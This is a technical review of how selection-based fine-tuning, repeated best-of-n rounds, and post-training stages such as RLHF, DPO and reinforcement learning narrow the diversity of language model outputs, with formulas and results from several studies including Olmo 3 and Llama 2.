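Dang and colleagues studied imitation without any ranking of the model's own answers. They trained Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-0.5B for ten epochs on about 30,000 rephrased mathematics problems with worked solutions from MetaMath, a public dataset. They drew 100 solutions to each test problem. Pass@1 kept rising during training, but pass@4 and pass@32 peaked much earlier. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, Gemma's solutions to the same problem became more alike in their final answers, arithmetic steps and meaning, and most of the probability ended up on a single line of reasoning.

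Pass@1 can rise while pass@32 falls. Suppose an early version of a model has a 40% chance of solving each of 100 problems. Its pass@1 is 40% and its pass@32 is nearly 100%. A later version always solves 55 of the problems and never solves the other 45, so both figures are 55%. Dang and colleagues found this kind of polarisation in Gemma, where average error fell but success rates varied more across problems.

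These results fit the single-winner argument, since the models saw the same solutions ten times. The effect was weaker in a larger model. When the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for five passes on 114,000 questions answered by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, pass@16 and pass@32 on competition problems kept rising, but more slowly than before.

*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) looked for the same effect in four published reasoning models and found no consistent collapse. Only one, S1.1-7B, learned by imitating a larger model's reasoning. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, it scored 5.7 points higher than its starting model in pass@1 and 13.5 points higher in pass@10. II-Thought, trained with reinforcement learning, gained 2.5 points in pass@1 and lost 3.6 in pass@10, but that loss is only about one problem, since the test has 30. S1.1-7B's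 gains are too large to dismiss this way, but they don't rule out narrowing, because a model that learns new skills from a stronger one can solve more problems while using fewer methods on each.

### Learning from a sampled correct answer

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) examines a method that uses correct answers as hints. One copy of the model, the teacher, sees the question and a correct answer drawn at random from the model's own attempts. Another copy, the student, sees only the question and writes its own attempt. Training then moves the student's probabilities for each next token towards the teacher's, using backward KL. This is not best-of-n distillation, because nothing ranks the correct answers against one another and the student doesn't copy the drawn answer directly, but it shows how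 learning from one sampled success at a time can favour common approaches.

Without an additional KL penalty, and with a teacher that doesn't change during training, the ideal student is

$$\pi(y\mid x)\propto\exp\!\big(\mathbb{E}_{c}\big[\log\pi_{\rm ref}(y\mid x,c)\big]\big),$$

where $c$ is the correct answer shown to the teacher. Suppose 75% of a model's correct solutions use algebra and 25% use geometry. A teacher that has seen an algebraic solution uses algebra 90% of the time, and one that has seen a geometric solution uses it 30% of the time. Weighted by how often each teacher appears, the average is still 75%, and a student trained with forward KL would stay there. Backward KL averages the logarithms instead, which raises the share of algebra to 81%. Here the direction matters even for a perfectly flexible model, because the student has to match two different teachers at once.

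The experiments compared self-distillation with GRPO on multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry, physics and materials science. These are the averages over the four subjects and three runs:

| | Qwen3-8B, pass@1 | Qwen3-8B, pass@16 | Olmo-3-7B, pass@1 | Olmo-3-7B, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 71.9% | 83.6% | 62.0% | 84.0% |
| Self-distillation | 72.7% | 78.7% | 69.1% | 75.5% |

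Self-distillation gave better single answers than GRPO, especially with Olmo, but gained less from repeated attempts. One exception was materials science, where the self-distilled Olmo had the higher pass@16, 84.1% compared with 79.6%. Multiple-choice questions make pass@16 hard to interpret, because with four options, a model guessing at random will pick the right one at least once in 16 tries 99% of the time. Some of GRPO's advantage on repeated attempts could therefore come from uncertainty between the options.

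A second task avoids this difficulty. Nicolicioiu and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B to find paths through graphs of 11 or 15 nodes, each with several valid routes. They measured variety by counting the categories of node, such as birds or fruits, that appeared in 64 answers. Self-distillation produced the least variety, and its model failed on graphs where some of the usual routes were broken. Showing the teacher more varied correct answers from other trained models did not solve the problem.

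### Training Gemma on its own best answers

Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues came closest to a direct test. In *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models* (2024), they had Gemma 2B write 16 answers to each training problem from MATH, a set of competition problems, and trained copies of the model on four different selections:

- the best of the 16, as scored by a verifier (a second Gemma 2B that estimates whether an answer is correct);
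- all 16 answers;
- 16 answers redrawn from the original set, with higher-scoring ones more likely to be drawn;
- an answer chosen by majority vote.

Only the first is best-of-n distillation by score. The second is a useful control because it involves no selection. Any loss of variety there would come from training alone, and a further loss in the first would suggest that selection also reduced variety. All four improved best-of-n accuracy over the untrained model, but that doesn't settle the question, because best-of-n accuracy also rises when single answers get better, and the comparison includes no measure of diversity.

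The same study has a more informative result for a version of STaR, which also trains on selected samples but uses a checker instead of a reward model. After training with 16 samples per problem, pass@32 fell from the starting model's 60.0% to 55%. That is a difference of about 25 problems on a 500-problem test, which is modest evidence that imitation narrowed the model's range.

Chow and colleagues proposed training the model for the success of its best answer among N, instead of for the success of a single answer. They call this inference-aware fine-tuning. One version trains only on correct answers and gives each a weight of

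$$\frac{N\,p^{N-1}(1-p)}{1-p^N},$$

where $p$ is the share of attempts at that problem that fail. With N = 16, a correct answer to a problem that the model fails nine times out of ten has a weight of 0.40. If the model fails only half the time, the weight is 0.0002. Training therefore does almost nothing to make fairly reliable answers more reliable. A reinforcement-learning version, trained with N = 32, raised pass@32 from 60.0% to 67.0%, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning slightly lowered it.

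The weighted version that uses only correct answers is the best comparison with STaR, which also trains the model on its own correct answers. With 16 samples per problem, the weighted version kept pass@32 at 60%. The five-point difference from STaR suggests that much of STaR's drop in pass@32 came from repeatedly training on problems the model could already solve.

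## What happens when the round is repeated?

Developers usually run more than one round. In each new round, the trained model replaces the reference model and generates new candidates, and the scorer selects among them again. If the new model matches the winners' distribution exactly in every round and the scorer never changes, simple arithmetic gives the outcome after any number of rounds.

### Five rounds of best-of-4

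The winner among n candidates scores no higher than an answer $y$ only if all n candidates do, which has probability $p_\le(y)^n$. In the second round the candidates come from a model for which this is already the chance for a single draw, so the winner's chance is $(p_\le(y)^n)^n=p_\le(y)^{n^2}$. After M rounds it is

$$p_\le(y)^{\,n^M}.$$

M perfect rounds of best-of-n therefore equal a single round of best-of-$n^M$. Sessa and colleagues built the iterative version of BOND on this identity. For n = 4 the rounds add up as follows:

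| Rounds | Equivalent single round | KL divergence from the first model | Average percentile of an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | best of 4 | 0.64 nats | 80th |
| 2 | best of 16 | 1.84 nats | 94th |
| 3 | best of 64 | 3.17 nats | 98.5th |
| 4 | best of 256 | 4.55 nats | 99.6th |
| 5 | best of 1,024 | 5.93 nats | 99.9th |

Repeating the round produces very strong selection with few candidates. Five rounds need only 20 candidates per prompt, compared with 1,024 for the equivalent single round. In the earlier example, two rounds are enough to raise the share of lists from 40% to 99.97%.

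Repeating the round may not make a rare answer common, although the identity suggests that it can. If the best possible answer has a probability of one in a thousand, best-of-1,024 returns it 64% of the time, but the first four candidates include it only 0.4% of the time. When they don't include it, a real model has no example to imitate and could reach that answer only by generalising from winning answers to other prompts.

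Sessa and colleagues tested repeated rounds on the XSum summaries, with n = 2 and n = 4. Every 1,000 training steps, they replaced the anchor, the model that supplies the candidates, with the current model. Scores levelled off in ordinary runs with n = 4, 8 and 16 but kept rising in the iterative runs, with about the same KL divergence for a given rank. The version used for Gemma has n = 2 and an anchor that gradually follows the trained model. An extra KL penalty keeps the model close to the anchor, but because the anchor also moves, the penalty only slows the drift. The strength of selection therefore depends on when the developer stops training. These experiments measured scores and divergence but did not measure variety.

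### When the best answer only usually wins

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) studies repeated selection by people. The image generator Midjourney shows its users four pictures per prompt, and the JourneyDB dataset collects the ones that users chose to enlarge. A model trained on such a dataset learns from pictures that people selected, even though no developer ran a reward model.

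People don't always pick the picture that they would rate highest, so the choice among K samples is a matter of probability:

$$P(x_k\text{ wins})=\frac{e^{r(x_k)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{r(x_j)}}.$$

A sample with a reward 1 point higher than another's is $e$, or about 2.7, times as likely to win. If the next model learns the winners' distribution exactly, each probability is multiplied by a factor $H_t(x)$. With $w(x)$ for $e^{r(x)}$ and $x_2,\dots,x_K$ for the competing samples from the current model,

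$$p_{t+1}(x)=H_t(x)\,p_t(x),\qquad H_t(x)=K\cdot\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{w(x)}{w(x)+w(x_2)+\dots+w(x_K)}\right].$$

The factor is always less than K, so a small K limits how much one round can favour any sample. As K grows, the rule approaches a simpler one known as an exponential tilt:

$$p_{t+1}(x)=p_t(x)\,\frac{e^{r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}]}.$$

Repeating the tilt $t$ times multiplies the original probabilities by $e^{t\,r(x)}$, up to a constant. The resulting distribution is the ideal RLHF solution with a KL penalty weight of $1/t$, so each extra round acts like weakening the penalty.

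Unlike best-of-n sampling, this kind of selection depends on the size of the reward differences. Suppose again that lists outscore paragraphs by 0.01 points and make up 40% of the first model's answers. Under the tilt, lists need about 500 rounds to reach 99%, while strict best-of-4 takes them past 99% in two rounds. Some randomness in the choice therefore protects variety when score differences are trivial, but it gives little protection when they are large. With a gap of 3 points, one round of the tilt raises lists from 40% to 93%.

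Ferbach and colleagues also prove how fast the average reward rises. With $r_*$ for the highest reward that the first model can reach,

$$\mathbb{E}_{p_{t+1}}[e^{r}]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}]+\frac{K-1}{K}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{p_t}[e^{r}]}{e^{r_*}}.$$

The guaranteed gain is proportional to the variance of $e^r$, so selection improves a model only while its outputs differ in reward. Suppose $e^r$ is 2 for half of the outputs and 1 for the rest. Under the tilt, the share of higher-reward outputs grows from 50% to 67%, 80%, 89% and 94% over four rounds. The average of $e^r$ rises by 0.17 in the first round but only 0.05 in the fourth, because by then most outputs have the same reward. With further rounds, the average approaches its maximum and the variance approaches zero.

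### Variety among equals

The variance that disappears is the variance of the reward. The outputs themselves can still differ. Ferbach and colleagues prove that if the first model gives the top-reward outputs some probability, the process converges to

$$p_*(x)=\frac{p_0(x)}{P_0(r=r_*)}\quad\text{for outputs with }r(x)=r_*,$$

and to zero for all others. This is the first model with everything below the top reward removed. If algebraic and geometric solutions both earn the top reward and the first model writes three algebraic solutions for every geometric one, the ratio is still three to one after endless rounds. *Faster WIND* derives the same limit for strict best-of-n selection.

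How much diversity remains after many rounds depends on how many outputs tie for the highest reward. In theory, all correct answers remain under a pass/fail checker, but a reward model almost never produces ties, so repeated rounds converge to a single output per prompt. In one toy experiment, Ferbach and colleagues had to assign the same reward to every point within a certain distance of the target to keep the distribution from shrinking to a single point.

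They also took an image generator trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and retrained it on its own selected images for ten rounds. In each round they generated 50,000 images and kept 2,500. When the reward was a classifier's probability that the image showed an aeroplane, the output collapsed to aeroplanes, as the theory predicts. In a second experiment, the reward was the classifier's confidence in whichever class it considered most likely. This reward was not designed to favour any class, but the class proportions became steadily more uneven, presumably because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. Selection can therefore reduce a model's diversity along a dimension that the reward was not meant to measure.

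### Mixing the original distribution back in

One remedy is to train each new model partly on data from the reference distribution. If a share $s$ of the training data consists of selected samples, then

$$p_{t+1}(x)=(1-s)\,p_{\rm ref}(x)+s\,p_t(x)\,H_t(x),$$

where $H_t$ is the multiplier from the selection rule. The first term guarantees that every answer keeps at least $1-s$ of its original probability, no matter how many rounds follow. In the example of lists and paragraphs, half reference data and half best-of-4 winners would leave paragraphs at about 30% indefinitely, down from 60%. Without reference data, two rounds nearly eliminate them.

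There is also a limit on how far any answer can rise, provided that $s$ is below $1/K$. Ferbach and colleagues show that the KL divergence from the reference distribution then never exceeds

$$\log\frac{1-s}{1-sK}.$$

For K = 4 and one selected sample in six, this is 0.92 nats. The CIFAR-10 experiment with classifier confidence used two real images for every selected one. The class proportions stayed roughly even, while the average reward rose and then levelled off.

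*Faster WIND* analyses a different kind of mixing, which multiplies distributions:

$$\pi_{t+1}\;\propto\;\big(\pi_t^{(n)}\big)^{\alpha_1}\,\pi_t^{\,\alpha_2}\,\pi_{\rm ref}^{\,1-\alpha_1-\alpha_2}.$$

Here $\pi_t^{(n)}$ is the best-of-n distribution of the current model. For suitable weights, the paper proves that the process settles at the equilibrium of a game between two copies of the model. Each copy tries to score at least as high as the other and pays a KL penalty of weight $\beta$ for moving away from the reference model. The equilibrium satisfies

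$$\pi_*(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\rm ref}(y)\,\Big[P_{y'\sim\pi_*}\big(r(y)\ge r(y')\big)\Big]^{1/\beta}.$$

For long answers without ties, this equation has a simple solution when $\beta$ is greater than 1. The equilibrium is then the best-of-N distribution of the reference model, with

$$N=\frac{\beta}{\beta-1}.$$

A weight of 4/3 therefore keeps the model at best-of-4 indefinitely. With a weight of 1 or less, the model keeps concentrating on the top of the ranking, whereas in the single-round formula a weight of 1 gives only best-of-2. The results differ because each answer is now compared with those of the current model, which improves every round, instead of those of a fixed reference model.

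The two kinds of mixing can therefore give opposite results. With n = 4, raising the reference model to the power 1/2 in the product can still allow complete concentration, because an answer that is very unlikely under the other factors stays unlikely. Drawing half of the training data from the reference model prevents this, because each answer keeps at least half of its original probability. "Mixing in" the reference model could mean either method, so readers may not be able to tell from that phrase alone whether variety survives.

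### Alternating between two scorers

Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, prove that a second scorer can preserve variety without any reference data. Before each selection, chance decides which scorer to use: the first with probability $q$, or the second with probability $1-q$. For large K the update is

$$p_{t+1}(x)=p_t(x)\left[q\,\frac{e^{r_1(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r_1}]}+(1-q)\,\frac{e^{r_2(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r_2}]}\right].$$

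If the second scorer's favourites become rare, its average reward falls. Each boost is divided by that average, so the remaining favourites get a larger boost whenever the second scorer makes the choice, which protects them from disappearing.

The proof assumes that both rewards are bounded. The answers that are nearly best for one scorer must not overlap with those that are nearly best for the other, and the first model must produce both kinds. Each scorer must give its own kind clearly higher scores than the other kind. All other answers must lose probability in every round, which excludes compromises that both scorers rate fairly highly, such as a paragraph followed by a short list, that might otherwise prevail.

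Under these assumptions, the share of the first kind ends up near $q$. The gap depends on leakage, which is the boost each scorer gives to the other's favourites as a fraction of the boost it gives to its own. If the two scorers are used equally often and leakage is at most 10%, the final share is between 44% and 56%. If leakage could be as high as 50%, the proof guarantees nothing. When leakage vanishes, the result is a weighted Nash bargaining solution, a standard definition of a fair compromise between two parties, with bargaining weights $q$ and $1-q$.

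The number of candidates also affects whether a minority preference survives. Suppose one scorer always prefers lists, the other always prefers paragraphs, and each selection is a strict best-of-4. If the paragraph scorer makes 30% of the choices, paragraphs settle at about 12% of answers. If it makes 20%, they die out, because it can't pick a paragraph when none of the four candidates is one. When paragraphs are rare, the chance that a set of four contains one is at most four times their share of answers, so a scorer that makes 20% of the choices leaves them with at most 80% of their previous share after each round. In general, a minority preference needs more than $1/n$ of the choices to survive, a threshold that the large-K theory does not capture.

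Falahati and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with scorers that favoured different classes. With two evenly used scorers, the final entropy of the classes was 1.10 nats. It fell to 0.79 when one scorer made 40% of the choices and to 0.04 when it made 30%. A 30–70 split between two classes would have an entropy of 0.61, so at 0.04 the minority class had almost vanished, contrary to the result for well-separated preferences. Five evenly used scorers gave 1.69 nats and better images. The researchers also retrained GPT-2, a small early language model, with two preferred answer lengths. The entropy of the lengths stayed higher when the two targets were further apart. Both experiments trained on selected samples, but length and image class are much simpler than the preferences of real users.

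### Llama 2

Meta trained Llama 2-Chat in five RLHF versions, and the first four used only rejection sampling fine-tuning. In each of these rounds, Meta sampled several answers to every prompt from the largest model, used the newest reward model to select the best, and trained on those. It also trained the smaller Llama 2 models on these answers, so they could inherit the largest model's loss of diversity without any selection from their own answers.

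Up to the third version, Meta took the winners only from the version immediately before. The third version was worse than its predecessor at writing rhyming lines, even though the models were improving overall. Meta then added the best answers from all earlier versions to the training data and reported considerable improvement, but published no figures. It also judged the decline in rhyming only by reading outputs. These observations fit the theory of mixing, since training on older winners keeps some probability on skills that the latest model has begun to lose. However, forgetting a skill is different from losing variety, since a model that no longer rhymes could still write many different poems.

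Meta measured variety separately by sampling 25 answers to each of ten creative and ten factual prompts and computing Self-BLEU, which is higher when answers share more word sequences. On factual prompts, later versions gave similar answers even at high temperatures. On creative prompts such as "Write a poem", raising the temperature still produced variety, much as it did before RLHF. Repeated selection therefore narrowed factual answers more than creative ones, and greater consistency on factual questions, such as the name of a capital city, is usually an improvement. Ten prompts of each kind is a small sample, though, and Self-BLEU can miss similarities in plot or mood between poems.

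Llama 2 also departed from the theory's assumption of a fixed scorer, because Meta collected new human comparisons and trained new reward models between rounds. If successive scorers have different quirks, an answer type that one gives low scores may become more common again under the next. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (Wei and Zhang, 2025) extends Ferbach and colleagues' model to cases where some choices follow a different reward. The average of the intended reward still rises every round if the two rewards are positively correlated across the current model's outputs, but it may fluctuate or fall if they are negatively correlated, even when real data is added.

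### A model that checks its own answers

In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran several rounds in which each model scored its own solutions. Untuned Qwen-1.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters each wrote 128 solutions to every GSM8K problem, then judged each solution correct or incorrect after writing out some reasoning. The researchers trained each model on the solutions it had accepted and repeated the process. This is rejection sampling fine-tuning, except that it keeps every accepted solution instead of only the highest-scoring one.

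Their main measure was the generation-verification gap, the difference in accuracy between the accepted solutions and all solutions. It can also be written as

$$\text{gap}=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,u)}{\mathbb{E}[w]},$$

where $w$ is 1 for an accepted solution and $u$ is 1 for a correct one. As in Ferbach and colleagues' result, progress requires variation. If the model accepts everything, or its verdicts no longer track correctness, filtering gains nothing.

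The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for small and large models. When the model judged solutions by the probability it assigned to the word "Correct", without reasoning first, the gap was nearly gone after one round. Part of the early improvement in accuracy came from learning the required answer format, and the gap does not include that part.

For the 7-billion-parameter model, pass@k rose over the rounds when k was small but fell when k was large. Song and colleagues suggest that the model can't recognise some rare correct answers and so converges on wrong ones. Suppose a model answers a hard question correctly 10% of the time and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. When judging its own answers, it accepts the right one 50% of the time and the wrong one 90% of the time. Suppose also that each round trains it to reproduce the distribution of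 accepted answers exactly. After three rounds, it gives the right answer only 1.9% of the time, and pass@32 falls from 97% to 45%. On easier questions, where the model is a better judge, the same process raises accuracy. Average pass@1 can therefore improve while the model becomes less likely to solve some questions even with many samples. Confidence measured by agreement between samples would rise as the wrong answer becomes more common.

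More rounds don't always improve scores with an outside judge either. *Faster WIND* reports three rounds with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a separate preference model. The average score on MT-Bench, a conversation test graded by GPT-4, fell from 7.86 to 7.78 for a variant of the BOND method used on Gemma and rose from 7.99 to 8.20 for the paper's own method. These differences are small, and the paper didn't measure variety.

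### Why equal answers don't stay equal

In theory, equally rewarded answers keep their proportions forever if the model learns from the entire distribution of winners, but real training uses a finite sample. Suppose again that a model solves a problem with algebra 75% of the time and geometry 25% of the time, and that the developer stores four correct solutions per round. There is a 32% chance that all four use algebra. A model that matched those four exactly would never use geometry on that problem again.

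Biologists call the same process genetic drift. With $m$ stored solutions per round, the chance that two answers to the problem use different methods shrinks on average by a factor of $1-1/m$ each round. With four solutions, that chance falls from 37.5% to about 9% in five rounds, even if selection favours neither method. Across many problems, the average share of geometry would stay at 25%, because some problems drift towards algebra and others towards geometry. Drift therefore reduces per-prompt diversity but can leave across-prompt diversity intact. Storing more solutions slows drift, and so does learning that carries over between similar problems.

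Reinforcement learning on checkable answers also seems to favour some correct answers over others. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes over a set of mathematics problems, with eight fresh attempts per problem. Each pass resembles a round of best-of-n distillation because the attempts come from the latest model, though the training method is different. They point to the same feedback loop as Dang and colleagues, in which training reinforces the most common correct solutions more than the others.

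From the fifth pass to the twentieth, average pass@1 on two harder test sets barely moved, from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. By the end, 64% of the training weight was on problems that the model solved in at least seven of its eight attempts, up from 16%. The model had little left to learn from these problems, but further training on them could still narrow its solutions. Pass@256 fell even though some problems that the starting model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training, because more problems stopped being solvable.

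### Spread to unsolved questions

A language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so training on one question can change its answers to another. The theories leave this out and treat each prompt separately. Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, looked for such effects in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Base, which they trained with GRPO rather than on selected samples. During training they counted how many questions each model had solved so far and how many different final answers it had produced. They then drew the same number of attempts from the models as they were before GRPO.

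The trained models tried fewer different answers on unsolved questions than the untrained models did, even though a question on which every attempt fails gives a model no reward signal to learn from. The trained models solved questions faster at first, but with enough attempts the untrained models solved more of the training set. Song and colleagues conclude that when a model learns to concentrate on fewer answers to solved questions, its answers to unsolved ones also narrow, where a wider search would be most useful. The comparison is imperfect because the set of unsolved questions differs between models.

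Rejection sampling fine-tuning with a pass/fail checker has the same structure. Questions without an accepted answer add no training data, but training on the others still changes how the model answers them. Repeating the round makes this more damaging, because a model that generates fewer different answers in one round is less likely to find its first correct one in the next. DIVE and multi-agent fine-tuning aim to preserve variety between rounds. When a reward model picks the best of n instead, every question adds an answer to the training data, even a hard question for which all n candidates are wrong. The next round then starts from a model trained to repeat those wrong answers.

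## How much variety do post-trained models lose, and at which stage?

Best-of-n distillation is usually only one part of post-training, which turns a base model that just continues text into a chat model. Supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning could each reduce the variety of the model's answers. Researchers compare versions of the same model from before and after each stage to find out which ones do.

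### Best-of-n sampling next to RLHF

Kirk and colleagues ran the first controlled comparison. They trained Meta's LLaMA 7B on human-written summaries of Reddit posts, then separately applied best-of-16 sampling, which involved no further training, and RLHF with PPO, using the same reward model for both. With GPT-4 as the judge, best-of-16 sampling produced the best summaries, followed by RLHF and then the supervised model.

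RLHF made summaries of the same post much more alike, in wording and in meaning. The researchers repeated the experiment with OPT, an older family of Meta models, in five sizes. These are the results for the largest, with 6.7 billion parameters, where best-of-n sampling used 64 candidates:

| | Supervised model | Best-of-64 sampling | RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-prompt, wording (EAD) | 0.79 | not reported | 0.07 |
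| Per-prompt, meaning (embedding distance) | 0.45 | not reported | 0.06 |
| Across-prompt, wording (EAD) | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Across-prompt, meaning (embedding distance) | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.73 |

After RLHF, 16 summaries of one post were nearly identical, but summaries of different posts were as varied as before. Smaller models lost some of this across-prompt diversity. Embedding distance fell from 0.73 to 0.63 in the smallest model, and LLaMA's diversity also dropped slightly. Kirk and colleagues take this as evidence that RLHF pushes a model towards one style of writing whatever the prompt. Best-of-n sampling lowered across-prompt embedding distance by at most 0.03 at any model size, so optimising for a reward model doesn't cause the loss by itself.

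The two missing figures would have been the most informative about selection. Measuring per-prompt diversity under best-of-64 sampling would have required 16 winners, and so 1,024 samples, per post. Without that measurement, the study can't show whether selection alone makes answers to the same prompt more alike.

Kirk and colleagues also tried to recover diversity by changing the weight of the KL penalty in RLHF. A heavier penalty should have kept the model closer to the more varied supervised model, but raising the weight from 0.01 to 1.0 reduced per-prompt diversity further and generally made the summaries worse. The optimum of the RLHF objective can't explain this result, so the training process itself probably contributed to the loss of diversity.

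The results may not extend beyond short texts. Kirk and colleagues also tested models trained to follow general instructions and found no meaningful differences in diversity. They suspect that their measures, designed for answers roughly one sentence long, work poorly on longer ones.

### Thirteen versions of Olmo 3

Karouzos and colleagues measured the loss of variety at each training stage in Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers publish the training data and intermediate versions. They compared 13 versions, each with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks, including summaries, code, mathematics, stories and questions about contested values, and drew 16 answers to each prompt.

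The versions come from three lines of training, called Think, Instruct and RL-Zero. Think models write out their reasoning before answering, and their supervised stage used about 2.3 million examples from only two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Instruct models answer directly and were trained on a wider range of sources. Both lines then went through DPO and reinforcement learning. RL-Zero models were trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, without the supervised or DPO stages. None of the three lines includes best-of-n distillation.

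The table gives the change in embedding distance at each stage, in percentage points of the base model's level, averaged over the 15 tasks:

| | Supervised stage | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The −38 for Instruct is relative to the base model, but Instruct training started from the supervised Think model, which had already lost 62 points. Instruct's own supervised stage therefore raised diversity from 38% of the base level to 62%. Diversity rose on 13 of the 15 tasks. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, embedding distance was 0.353 in the base model, 0.119 after the Think stage and 0.327 after the Instruct stage. On WildBench, a collection of real user requests, it fell further in the Instruct stage, from 0.160 to 0.129.

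DPO removed about a tenth of the Think model's remaining diversity and more than a third of the Instruct model's. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that the Think model had already lost so much diversity that DPO had little left to remove. These figures are averages, and the effect varied widely between tasks. In the Instruct line, DPO lowered diversity by 63 points on predicting a program's output but raised it by 21 points on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning then lowered diversity on GSM8K by 37 points.

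The 93% for RL-Zero is weaker evidence than it looks that reinforcement learning doesn't reduce variety, since some of the variety may have survived simply because training changed these models little. They solved 50% to 61% of GSM8K problems, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the final Think model. An AI judge preferred their stories to the base model's about half the time, but preferred the Think and Instruct stories 97% of the time.

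Results from one RL-Zero model support this reading. After training on a general mix of tasks, its answers to everyday instructions beat the base model's in 77% of comparisons, while the embedding distance between its answers fell by about half, from 0.319 to 0.155. Another RL-Zero model, trained to follow precise formatting instructions, lost almost as much variety on the same prompts but won only 33% of comparisons, so losing variety doesn't guarantee better answers.

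*I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) found a more regular decline. It compared a base model with its supervised, DPO and reinforcement-learning versions on two sets of prompts, and diversity fell at every stage on both sets. The researchers had registered these comparisons in advance, so they could not have picked them to suit the results. Diversity fell after supervised fine-tuning and DPO in both studies, but reinforcement learning slightly raised it in the other study's Think line.

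### Similar ideas in different words

Olmo 3 lost variety in the meaning of its answers. By the Vendi score, 16 answers from the base model were equivalent to about 3.4 different ones on average, compared with about 1.8 for the finished models. The Think model's stories had a richer vocabulary, and its wording score also rose on questions about contested values from the PRISM dataset, from 0.24 to 0.74, while embedding distance fell from 0.41 to 0.09.

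The Think model's final answers to these questions still contradicted one another more often than they agreed, according to the NLI measure. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether these contradictions were different points of view or just incoherence. Agreement was more common than contradiction in the Instruct model's answers.

Kirk and colleagues, by contrast, found a large loss of wording variety. The results differ partly because they measured the loss from a supervised model, whereas Karouzos and colleagues measured it from the base model. But the different starting points can't explain the whole gap. On Reddit summaries, a task both studies used, the Instruct line's wording score was 0.69 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.68 at the end of training. DPO and reinforcement learning left wording variety almost unchanged in that line, whereas PPO nearly eliminated it in Kirk and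 colleagues' tests on OPT. The effect of preference tuning may therefore depend on the algorithm and its settings.

The low sampling temperature of 0.6 probably doesn't explain most of the 62% loss. The recommended setting for the base model is 1.0, and Karouzos and colleagues found that lowering it to 0.6 reduced the base model's embedding distance by 11% on average. However, they also changed a second sampling setting in this check, so it doesn't isolate the effect of temperature.

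### Does switching off the reasoning help?

Karouzos and colleagues tested whether the Think models give similar answers because their reasoning reaches the same conclusion every time. They made the models skip their reasoning by inserting an empty reasoning section before the answer. They report that diversity did not recover on any task and conclude that the loss of diversity is in the models' learned weights, not a result of reasoning before answering.

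On most tasks, the study's figures support its claim that switching off reasoning does not restore variety, but summaries are an exception. Without reasoning, the final Think model's embedding distance doubled from 0.161 to 0.323 on Reddit summaries and roughly doubled on two sets of news articles. The summaries also got worse. The share that an AI judge preferred to the reference summary fell from 38% to 13% on Reddit posts, and from 98% to 50% on one of the news sets. On GSM8K, embedding distance stayed at about 0.05 while accuracy fell from 93% to 75%. Switching off reasoning is therefore a poor way to regain variety, but the claim that it never does so is too strong. The study measured only final answers, so it can't show whether the reasoning itself had become less varied.

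### Are the lost answers only mistakes?

A base model makes many mistakes, and mistakes tend to differ from one another. If training removes them, measured diversity falls, but users lose nothing of value. Karouzos and colleagues tested this possibility on six tasks with checkable answers. They measured embedding distance twice, once among all 16 answers and once among the correct ones. If $D_a$ is the distance among all answers and $D_c$ the distance among correct ones, the share of the loss that remains after setting mistakes aside is

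$$\frac{D_c^{\rm base}-D_c^{\rm trained}}{D_a^{\rm base}-D_a^{\rm trained}}.$$

For the final Instruct model, their measurements give:

| Task | All answers, base → Instruct | Correct answers, base → Instruct | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise instructions (IFEval) | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% |
| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% |
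| Programming functions (HumanEval) | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% |

Removing mistakes explains nearly all of the loss on HumanEval and very little of it on IFEval. Karouzos and colleagues report similar results for most tasks, with the share not explained by removing mistakes at 83% for IFEval, 57% to 64% for mathematics and under 10% for HumanEval. Their figure for MBPP, 38%, differs from the one calculated here, so the split can depend on the method. The structural distance between correct MBPP programs fell from 0.93 in the base model to 0.69 in the Instruct model and 0.59 in the Think model, which suggests that correct programs did become less varied.

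The HumanEval result is less certain because the base model solved only 1.6% of those problems on the first attempt. Its correct answers therefore come from a small and probably easy set of problems, and easy problems may have fewer different solutions.

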